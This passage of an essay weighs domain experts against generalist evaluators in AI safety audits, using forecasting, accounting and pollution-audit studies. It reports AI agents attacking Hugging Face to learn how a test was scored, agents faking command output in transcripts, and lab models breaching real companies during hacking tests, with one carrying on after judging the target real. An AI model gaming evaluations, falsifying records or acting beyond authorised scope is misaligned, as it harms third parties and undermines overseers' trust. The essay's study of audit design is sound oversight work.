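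An auditor still needs engineers. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be. The engineers were especially good at noticing tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

In a safety audit, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. A test that rejects correct answers understates a model's ability. When that ability is dangerous, understating it is worse than overstating it, because the auditor may clear a model she should have stopped. Any auditor who accepted developers' scores on these tests without checking them, even a mathematician or an engineer, would have accepted the errors too. The third premise is therefore probably true, but an expert improves the odds of discovery only if the audit gives her the time and data to check for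 herself.

### When expert judgement is reliable

The needed experts exist, but few people outside the developers know how to train the largest models. How well these experts judge depends on what they have had a chance to learn.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities, which takes practice and prompt feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Kahneman and Klein had opposite reputations and expected to disagree, but they mostly did not. Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who often made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli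 army and felt sure of his judgements, then learned from the candidates' results that his judgements were almost worthless.

Network security partly meets both conditions. A penetration tester learns within hours or days whether an attack has worked, and the same weaknesses recur across companies, so her opinion on whether an intruder could reach a developer's model weights is very useful. Defenders get poorer feedback because they learn nothing from intrusions that nobody detects. AI agents also make the environment less regular. A tester's sense of what attackers try comes mostly from human attackers, who get tired and rarely work in groups of several hundred.

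A virologist can be reliable on one question about pandemic risk and unreliable on another. She has watched cells live or die thousands of times, so she can probably say whether a protocol would work in her own hands. She has much less experience of beginners working alone with an AI model, and none of a pandemic that started that way. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers had also consulted experts when planning the trial and expected growing cells to be especially hard, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but participants found it much easier than expected.

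Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them, meets the conditions worst. Nobody has seen a full-scale case, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Smaller incidents provide some feedback, but they have sometimes surprised the experts. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the incident's outside investigators, who studies such behaviour, describes it as "absolutely wild". An auditor should therefore give little weight to a specialist's confidence that a model is safe or unsafe unless the specialist can point to evidence.

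These conditions apply to intuitive judgement, and a good audit doesn't rest on intuition alone. A virologist who can't tell by instinct whether beginners would succeed can still help run a trial. But the trial took eight weeks, plus time for planning and analysis, and developers release new models every few months. When an audit has only days, the team will often have to use expert opinion instead, even on questions where it is least reliable.

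### How experts and generalist forecasters compare

A forecasting tournament allows a more direct comparison of specialists and generalists. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events but no special knowledge of the subject. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

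The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, experts gave the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for superforecasters. If those figures are right, knowledge of the field helped, but the experts were still not very reliable.

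In the same summary, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and months of structured debate did little to narrow the gap. The results so far can't settle which group is closer to the truth, because accuracy in forecasting a mathematics score is only weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. The experts' better record on AI progress counts somewhat in their favour. But people who believe a technology is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so a panel of specialists may start out more worried than the evidence warrants.

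Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well models would do on written tests, but in 2025 forecasters overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory trial. An auditor therefore can't correct for these errors by adding a fixed amount of caution to what experts tell her. She has to ask what kind of question they are answering and whether anyone has checked their answers to questions of that kind.

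### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, published in August 2026, is a hard case for the view that an audit mainly needs expertise. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to explain why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. Few people outside AI developers know more about the subject than these three. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems that may act against their developers' wishes.

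They were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word that a model processes).

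Their knowledge of AI systems helped them interpret this. For example, they concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. A security firm might have treated the attack as ordinary data theft.

But much of what they learned came from having more time and data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A trained auditor would make the same kind of completeness check. Until the third visit, they also mistook a recurring term in the messages for a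 phase of the agents' joint project, when it was the name of an agent.

The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages. Greenblatt later wrote, as Mother Jones reports, that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In the version of the report on Redwood Research's website, the investigators add that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

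They were candid about what they could not establish:

- They couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI did not make it available.
- They couldn't rule out that agents had tampered with the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of some commands. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones.
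- They estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board, and they didn't know why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July.

Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how far the security breach had gone, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

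Someone with other skills could have helped a little. A network security specialist, for example, could have traced the extent of the breach if OpenAI had allowed it. But no additional expertise would have let three people read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days. Wijk and colleagues knew the subject thoroughly, yet they still had to take OpenAI's word on several points, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that the company had never meant to release the main model. They depended on OpenAI's account because the company controlled what they could see and how long they could look, whereas the case for domain experts attributes auditors' dependence on developers to ignorance.

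## The case for generalist evaluators

A developer can understand a hazard perfectly well and still mishandle it. Suppose its biologists warn that a model is dangerous, and managers release it anyway because a competitor is about to launch. A virologist on the audit team would agree with the biologists, but she might never ask what happened to their warning. People who want generalists to lead audits have cases like this in mind. They argue as follows:

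1. Many failures lie in the organisation, such as ignored warnings, weak controls and deadline pressure, and these look much the same whether the hazard is a virus or a cyberattack.
2. An evaluator who applies one method to several developers can compare them.
3. Specialists look for the harms they know.
4. Testing AI models is a skill that hazard-domain experts usually lack.

Advocates of generalist evaluators conclude that a generalist should run the audit and call in specialists as needed. But their claim about organisations favours a trained auditor, while their claim about testing favours a machine-learning researcher, so a reader could accept one claim without the other.

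### Failures in the organisation

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the subjects of an audit into three levels. At the model level, an auditor checks dangerous abilities and safeguards. At the system level, she checks the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. At the governance level, she checks who can stop a release and how warnings reach them. They argue that weak access controls, poor oversight and flawed safety processes can make a catastrophe more likely, and that model tests mostly don't cover these problems.

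Findings at the three levels also go out of date at different speeds. Results about a model age quickly because people find new ways around its safeguards and developers release a major new model roughly every 110 days. Lines of authority change much less often. By the paper's ratings, ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of the system-level work without knowing much machine learning, and governance reviews need hardly any special technical tools. These ratings are plausible, but they are judgements rather than measurements.

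Organisational failures still involve technical questions. Suppose an auditor finds a memo showing that a manager overruled an engineer who objected to a release. Any large company has plenty of such memos, and most of the objections turn out not to matter. A generalist can establish that company policy required a written answer and that nobody wrote one, but she can't tell whether the engineer was right. She may need a domain expert to judge how much harm the broken procedure could have done.

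### Comparing developers

If one developer reports that its model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 40% on a different set, nobody can tell which model is better at hacking. An evaluator could find out by giving both models the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. Even a mediocre test could rank them correctly if it understated every model's ability by about the same amount. But a decision to release a model usually depends on how dangerous it is, and a test that understates every model's ability could make dangerous models appear safe enough to release.

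This kind of comparison is still mostly an aspiration. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must contain.

Using the same method for every developer also spreads any faults in it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests that the security firm Irregular ran or helped to build. The companies disclosed the break-ins separately over seven weeks, so the incidents looked unrelated. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has since confirmed that all four had the same cause. If a different evaluator had built each developer's test environment, a mistake in one would probably have affected only that developer.

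On the other hand, a shared evaluator can pass a warning from one client to the others. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, and Meta says this was how it learned of its own case.

The accident also allowed an unplanned comparison of how the models behaved once they were inside a real company. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped each time it realised the system was real. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was probably real and carried on, while an unreleased Anthropic model stopped. A handful of runs described by the models' own developers is weak grounds for ranking the models. But an evaluator with the transcripts from all four companies could compare them properly, which no developer could do alone.

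Better records would limit the damage from a fault shared across clients' tests. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that evaluators record the test environment's version and network settings for every run. If a fault turned up in one client's tests, the evaluator could then tell other clients whether it had affected theirs.

### Looking for the harms one knows

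A well-known experiment on radiologists seems to support the claim that specialists miss what they are not looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

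But the researchers also gave the task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. So expertise didn't cause the blindness, and may even have reduced it a little. The more likely cause was the instruction to look for nodules. A generalist whose instructions list five risks may be just as likely to miss a sixth.

Something similar may have happened in the hacking tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the earliest breach dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. The tests were meant to measure whether a model could find a hidden piece of text, and for three months nobody seems to have asked whether the computers it attacked were real.

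The claim is true, but generalists have the same weakness. A generalist has an advantage only if her brief is broader, or if she has seen enough kinds of failure to wonder about things outside it. An audit team could get much of the same benefit by telling one member, whatever her background, to ignore the checklist and look for anything odd.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

Poor elicitation, which evaluators call under-elicitation, can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose an AI agent can break into a certain kind of network on 5% of its attempts. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

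chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who runs the agent once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Now suppose that better tools, such as a program that scans for open connections, would raise its success rate to 20%. The table gives the tester's chance of seeing the agent succeed at least once:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools (5% per attempt) | 5% | 40% | 92% |
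| Better tools (20% per attempt) | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Although the model is the same throughout, a tester working under the conditions in the top left corner will probably report that the model can't break in, and one working under those in the bottom right will almost certainly report that it can. Even ten failures in a row are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such runs.

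A virologist or a penetration tester may know none of this, but she knows how many attempts are realistic. A hacker can leave an agent to try 50 times overnight, and he will know when it gets in. A beginner who follows a model's instructions for growing a virus may need weeks for each attempt, and he can't easily tell a good protocol from a bad one. A success rate of one in 50 would therefore be alarming for hacking but much less so for growing a virus.

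Skill at elicitation is also of limited use without enough time. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

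The claim that domain experts lack testing skill is truer of individuals than of organisations. Most virologists have never tested a model, but SecureBio does so routinely, as does Irregular in cybersecurity.

### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular had about 50 employees in September 2026, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. In the tests that went wrong, a model had to break into a fictional company's systems. It was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers had a live connection. Some of the fictional companies shared names with real ones.

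The companies' accounts of the cause differ in emphasis:

- Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report. Its model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a weakness in an outside service.
- Anthropic spoke of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Its most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which took login credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems.
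- Google said that Gemini guessed a password in one case, and in two others used credentials that it had found in public code repositories. It did not regard this as misalignment and had not thought it worth disclosing, because the companies suffered no harm.
- Irregular said that no model had escaped from a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later put the problem down to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended" and that his firm fixed them the same day.

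All four have an interest in how the public divides the blame, and Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details. Even so, Irregular probably knew enough about security to avoid the fault, because cutting a computer off from the internet is elementary and the firm was able to fix the fault within a day.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Somebody could have tried to open a public website from one of the machines before each set of runs. Auditors learn to run such tests routinely, rather than accept that a control works because two parties each believe the other has set it up.

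Some of the fault lay in how the AI agents were run. Lowenstein Sandler also notes that the instructions didn't limit where the models could look. A human penetration tester who stumbled into a stranger's customer database would probably stop and call somebody. Opus 4.7 sometimes reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, which is somewhat understandable because it had been told it was in a simulation. Someone with long experience of agents would expect one to search elsewhere when its intended target doesn't respond, and would have someone watching the transcripts.

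The Irregular cases are good evidence that security knowledge is not enough to run these tests safely, but they don't show that a generalist would have done better, and another incident that summer counts against that conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for many kinds of risk, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, so sealing the test environment correctly is only part of the solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to failures of operational security and partly to the models themselves, which were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

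### Whether specialist auditors do better in accounting

AI auditing is too young for anyone to compare the records of specialists and generalists, but accounting researchers have compared the two in financial auditing for more than 20 years. Large accounting firms audit companies in every industry, but each tends to be strong in a few. The researchers have studied whether a firm that specialises in airlines, for example, audits airlines better.

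Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the client's accounts. They usually examine accruals, which are income or costs recorded before cash changes hands. Some accruals are normal, and a statistical model can predict them from factors such as sales growth. The unexplained remainder, known as discretionary accruals, may mean that managers have been adjusting their profits, so a good auditor should keep it small.

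Balsam, Krishnan and Yang (2003), in *Auditor Industry Specialization and Earnings Quality*, studied clients of the largest American audit firms in the 1990s. They used six measures of specialisation, most based on a firm's share of an industry's audit market. Specialists' clients had smaller discretionary accruals, even after the researchers adjusted for size and other differences. Reichelt and Wang (2010) found the same with later data, measuring specialisation by city as well as nationally. Firms that led an industry in their city were also more likely to warn that a client might not survive the coming year. Across these and similar studies, the difference in discretionary accruals was between 0.3% and 2% of the client's assets.

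One reason for doubt is how specialists are defined. If the specialist is the audit firm with the largest share of an industry, measured by its clients' sales or assets, then the firm that audits the industry's largest companies counts as the specialist. Large companies tend to have steadier accounts than small ones, so their discretionary accruals are smaller no matter who audits them. Comparing specialists with other auditors therefore partly means comparing large companies with small ones. The earlier studies adjusted for size, but they treated the relationship between size and accruals as a straight line when it is curved.

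Minutti-Meza (2010), in *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, tried to compare specialist auditors' clients with similar companies that had non-specialist auditors. He began with 75,188 annual accounts of American companies from 1988 to 2008. In the whole set, with the usual adjustments, specialists' clients had lower discretionary accruals than other companies, by about 0.3% of assets, much as earlier researchers had found. He then paired each specialist's client with a non-specialist's client in the same industry whose financial year ended in the same month and whose assets differed by no more than 50%. Among the candidates, he chose the one whose share price had moved most like the specialist's client's over the previous four years.

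He found matches for 5,479 clients of national specialists, and among these pairs the difference was no longer statistically significant. The same was true for signs of manipulated revenue and for how often auditors warned that a client might fail.

He also ran a simulation that shows how the illusion could arise. He randomly assigned the real companies to five imaginary auditors and called the one with the largest share of each industry its specialist. In 97.4% of 1,000 runs, the imaginary specialists seemed to do better, by an average of 0.25% of assets, though they had no expertise. The simulation isn't perfect, because real specialists had audited many of the large companies, and some of their influence may remain in the accounts.

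The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided another test because it forced the firm's clients to change auditors. Among 393 of them, moving to or from a specialist made no clear difference to the accounts. However, some of Andersen's staff joined the new firms and kept auditing the same companies, which weakens this evidence.

The published version of the study, Minutti-Meza (2013), concludes that a firm's market share in an industry is not a reliable indicator of audit quality, but that industry knowledge may still matter. In experiments that Minutti-Meza cites, auditors who knew the client's industry detected errors more accurately and judged risks better. These results are compatible, because a firm's market share may not match the industry knowledge of the auditor it sends. *Can Auditor Expertise Contribute to Positive Contagion* (2020) reports that specialist auditors limit the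 manipulation of profits better than non-specialists do, even in industries outside their specialty. If so, part of what looks like industry knowledge may be general skill, though clients' characteristics could explain this result too.

The accounting evidence is a reason not to trust an AI audit firm's reputation as a specialist. If careful developers are more likely to hire biosecurity specialists, the specialists' clients will look safer even if the specialists find nothing. There are too few frontier developers to correct for this by matching similar ones.

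Every auditor in these studies was a trained accountant, so the studies don't show that AI auditors can do without knowledge of the hazards. An accountant who has never audited an airline can still read an airline's accounts, but a model tester who has never worked in a laboratory is much further from understanding a protocol for growing a virus. A generalist in an AI audit may entirely lack the basic competence that everyone in the studies had.

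### Certifying the paperwork

An auditor who knows procedure but not the hazard might find the paperwork in order and pass a dangerous model, much as a European certifier passed the maker of defective breast implants. People who sell audits have had similar doubts. According to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, EY's global technology chief said in 2024 that AI audits might come to look more like a bank's risk management than a certifying mark, because he didn't know how one would technically provide such a mark.

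New York City has tried something similar with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer who uses such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit consists largely of one calculation. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't define an acceptable ratio or require the auditor to check how the tool treats older or disabled applicants. It also doesn't require her to check whether the tool picks good employees, so she could correctly audit a tool that does no better than random selection.

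Few employers got even that far. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply. The paper's title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell a company that ignores the law from one that has no tool covered by it.

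The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law provides mixed evidence about generalists. It is a clear example of how an audit can meet every requirement and still fail to serve its purpose. But an occupational psychologist would have calculated the same ratios as an accountant, because the law required nothing else. Government auditors, who are also generalists, exposed the weak enforcement. However, they were checking compliance, and their figures don't measure how many of the tools treated applicants unfairly.

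Defenders of generalists can therefore reply that bad criteria produce empty audits, whoever carries them out. If a standard requires evidence that a model can't help a beginner make a virus, the auditor can't satisfy it with a policy document and has to hire a virologist. This is a good reply when people already know what evidence to ask for. They partly know this for biological misuse, since Hong and colleagues have shown what a proper trial looks like. But there is no agreed test for models that pursue aims their developers never intended. The auditor has to judge the developer's argument for herself, and a generalist who has never trained a large model may not be able to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

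## How conflicts of interest change what auditors find and report

A generalist may accept a developer's bad safety argument because she can't follow it, but even an expert who sees the flaws may accept it if rejecting it could lose her a client, a future job or a friendship. Such conflicts of interest mainly lower the second factor in audit quality, the chance that an auditor reports what she has found.

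### Six conflicts and who has them

An auditor can have any of six conflicts of interest, and having one doesn't mean having the others, though discussions of independence tend to concentrate on who pays. METR takes no fees from developers, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to CNBC, but Accenture is so large that losing the contract would hardly affect it.

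| Conflict | How it could distort an audit | Who is more exposed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company chooses and pays the auditor | Strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones | Firms that live on AI evaluation, whether generalist or specialist, because they have only a handful of possible clients. A virologist with a university salary can do without the fee |
| The auditor needs continued access | She softens a report so that the company lets her back in | Generalist evaluators such as METR, whose work depends on studying many developers' models year after year. An expert who answers one question loses little |
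| The auditor holds shares in the company | A bad report makes her poorer | Experts in training large models, many of whom earned shares as employees |
| The auditor hopes for a job there | She avoids offending a future employer | Model testers and experts in training, whose skills developers want most. Most virologists can have a full career without AI companies |
| The auditor reviews her own earlier advice | She would have to admit her own mistake | Domain experts who helped to design a developer's tests, and consulting firms that also advise the company |
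| The auditor shares the developer's outlook or social circle | She doesn't question assumptions that everyone she knows accepts | Evaluators and training experts who come from the AI safety field. Accountants and virologists mostly move in other circles |

People with careers in AI are more exposed than people with careers elsewhere to every conflict in the table except the one from earlier advice. A developer can therefore reduce several conflicts at once by having a university virologist assess biological risk, provided she didn't help write the tests. It has no similar option outside AI for assessing whether models pursue unintended aims.

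The expertise that auditors need often gives them a conflict of interest. METR's founder, Barnes, has written that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, and those people are the most likely to receive a job offer from a company they have audited. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare assessors who take such jobs to regulators who move to firms they once oversaw.

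An auditor can also have more than one conflict of interest at once. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen had a financial reason to keep Enron as a client, and where its consultants had advised on a transaction, its auditors were also checking their own firm's work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

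The best evidence that conflicts of interest change audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 of these factories.

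The auditors had the right qualifications. Every team of four had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors probably often skipped measurements and made up the results.

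For a random half of the factories, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

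At the factories that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. For particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

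Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Average factory emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Differences in auditors' skill can't explain the result, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at factories under the new one. Each firm's staff had the same degrees and used the same methods at every factory. These domain experts knew how to measure pollution, but many of them reported false figures when the factory chose and paid them.

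### What the experiment can and cannot credit

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because every factory under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe an auditor whatever the official fee is. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will skimp on it.

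There is some evidence about the effects of the separate parts, though it is weaker than the evidence from the experiment itself. The researchers found signs that linking pay to accuracy in the second year improved reporting further. They also estimated that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could usually have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings. Money alone therefore probably didn't make auditors honest, and the risk that someone would check their figures probably mattered a good deal.

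Some proposals call for a pooled fund to pay for AI audits. The Gujarat study doesn't support such a fund if developers still choose their evaluators, because Gujarat's central fund came with assigned auditors and repeated measurements.

Repeating measurements would be harder in AI. A chimney reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat it ten days later. Someone could repeat a test of a model's hacking ability in much the same way if the developer kept the exact version tested. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold in a company's safety framework, neither has obviously misreported, and someone would have to decide the right answer before paying a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

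### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the risk. Investors relied on these grades. A bank that expected a grade it disliked could switch to a more compliant agency (Keller Scholl, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*). Many securities with the top grade, AAA, later lost much of their value.

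Bad ratings don't prove a conflict of interest, because the agencies also made honest mistakes. For example, their models greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole United States at once. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help to separate the causes:

- Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency. The ratings team had more to do with winning business, while the surveillance team watched securities after their sale. The surveillance team judged complex bundles of loans more accurately, and the difference between the teams predicted which ratings the agency would later have to lower.
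- Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business to lose.

Neither study assigned conflicts at random, so other differences between the teams or the agencies may explain part of the results. But a lack of skill wouldn't easily explain why the second gap grew with the amount of business at stake. Both studies also suggest that an agency can publish a wrong answer even when it employs people who know the right one.

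Scholl fears the same from AI auditors whom developers choose and pay. He thinks they would compete on speed and cost and do only what the rules require. The rating agencies' penalties came years late and never threatened their survival, and the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. A lenient auditor of catastrophic risk might wait even longer for a penalty, because she looks as good as a strict one in any year without a catastrophe.

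Rating agencies graded thousands of securities, so banks soon learned which agency was lenient on which kinds, but frontier developers have commissioned too few audits to learn as much about their evaluators. The comparison is also weaker because these evaluators have mostly been nonprofits whose staff work on AI risks, and many of them would probably rather lose a client than clear a dangerous model. That may change if for-profit firms come to do most of the audits.

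### Bias that an auditor doesn't notice

An auditor who means to be honest can still reach the conclusion her client wants. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010) by asking people to estimate the value of a fictional company. Everyone had the same information, but some acted as auditors for the buyer and others for the seller. The seller's auditors gave higher values, even in private estimates where the researchers paid them for accuracy, so they seem to have believed their biased figures.

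This finding can be true even though auditors in the Gujarat experiment became much more truthful within two years. Auditors who invent readings know they are doing it, so unlike those who sincerely misjudge a company, they can stop when the risk of discovery rises. Random assignment also weakened the ties between factories and auditors, and according to the psychologists, those ties are what bias judgement.

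Bias can affect an auditor's judgement only where the evidence is open to interpretation, as it often is in AI audits. When an auditor tests whether a model can break into a network, the model either succeeds or fails, so wishful thinking can't distort the result much, though it can affect how hard the auditor tries to make the model succeed. Deciding whether a developer's evidence shows that a model has no hidden aims is entirely a matter of judgement, and the auditors best able to make that judgement also tend to have the closest ties to the developer.

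The make-up of an audit team can also affect what it reports. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when the factory rather than the brand paid for the audit. The researchers had data only on reported violations, so they couldn't be sure how many each team missed. Still, the finding about return visits casts some doubt on much of the case for embedding evaluators in AI developers for months, which rests on the idea that auditors who know a company well should find more. Teams could include a newcomer on each visit at little cost.

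In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Disclosing conflicts without reducing them can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was too high.

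Advisers who gained from high guesses gave higher figures than other advisers, and went higher still when they knew the guesser had learned of the conflict. Guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel free to put their own interests first once the guesser has been warned.

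Unlike auditors, the coin advisers in this game had no reputation to protect, and nobody else could check their figures. An evaluator who discloses a conflict shows regulators and rival evaluators where to look, and some of them have the skill to check her work. The experiment is better evidence about ordinary readers, who may learn that an auditor needs the developer's goodwill but not know how much to discount her report.

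### What AI evaluators have left out

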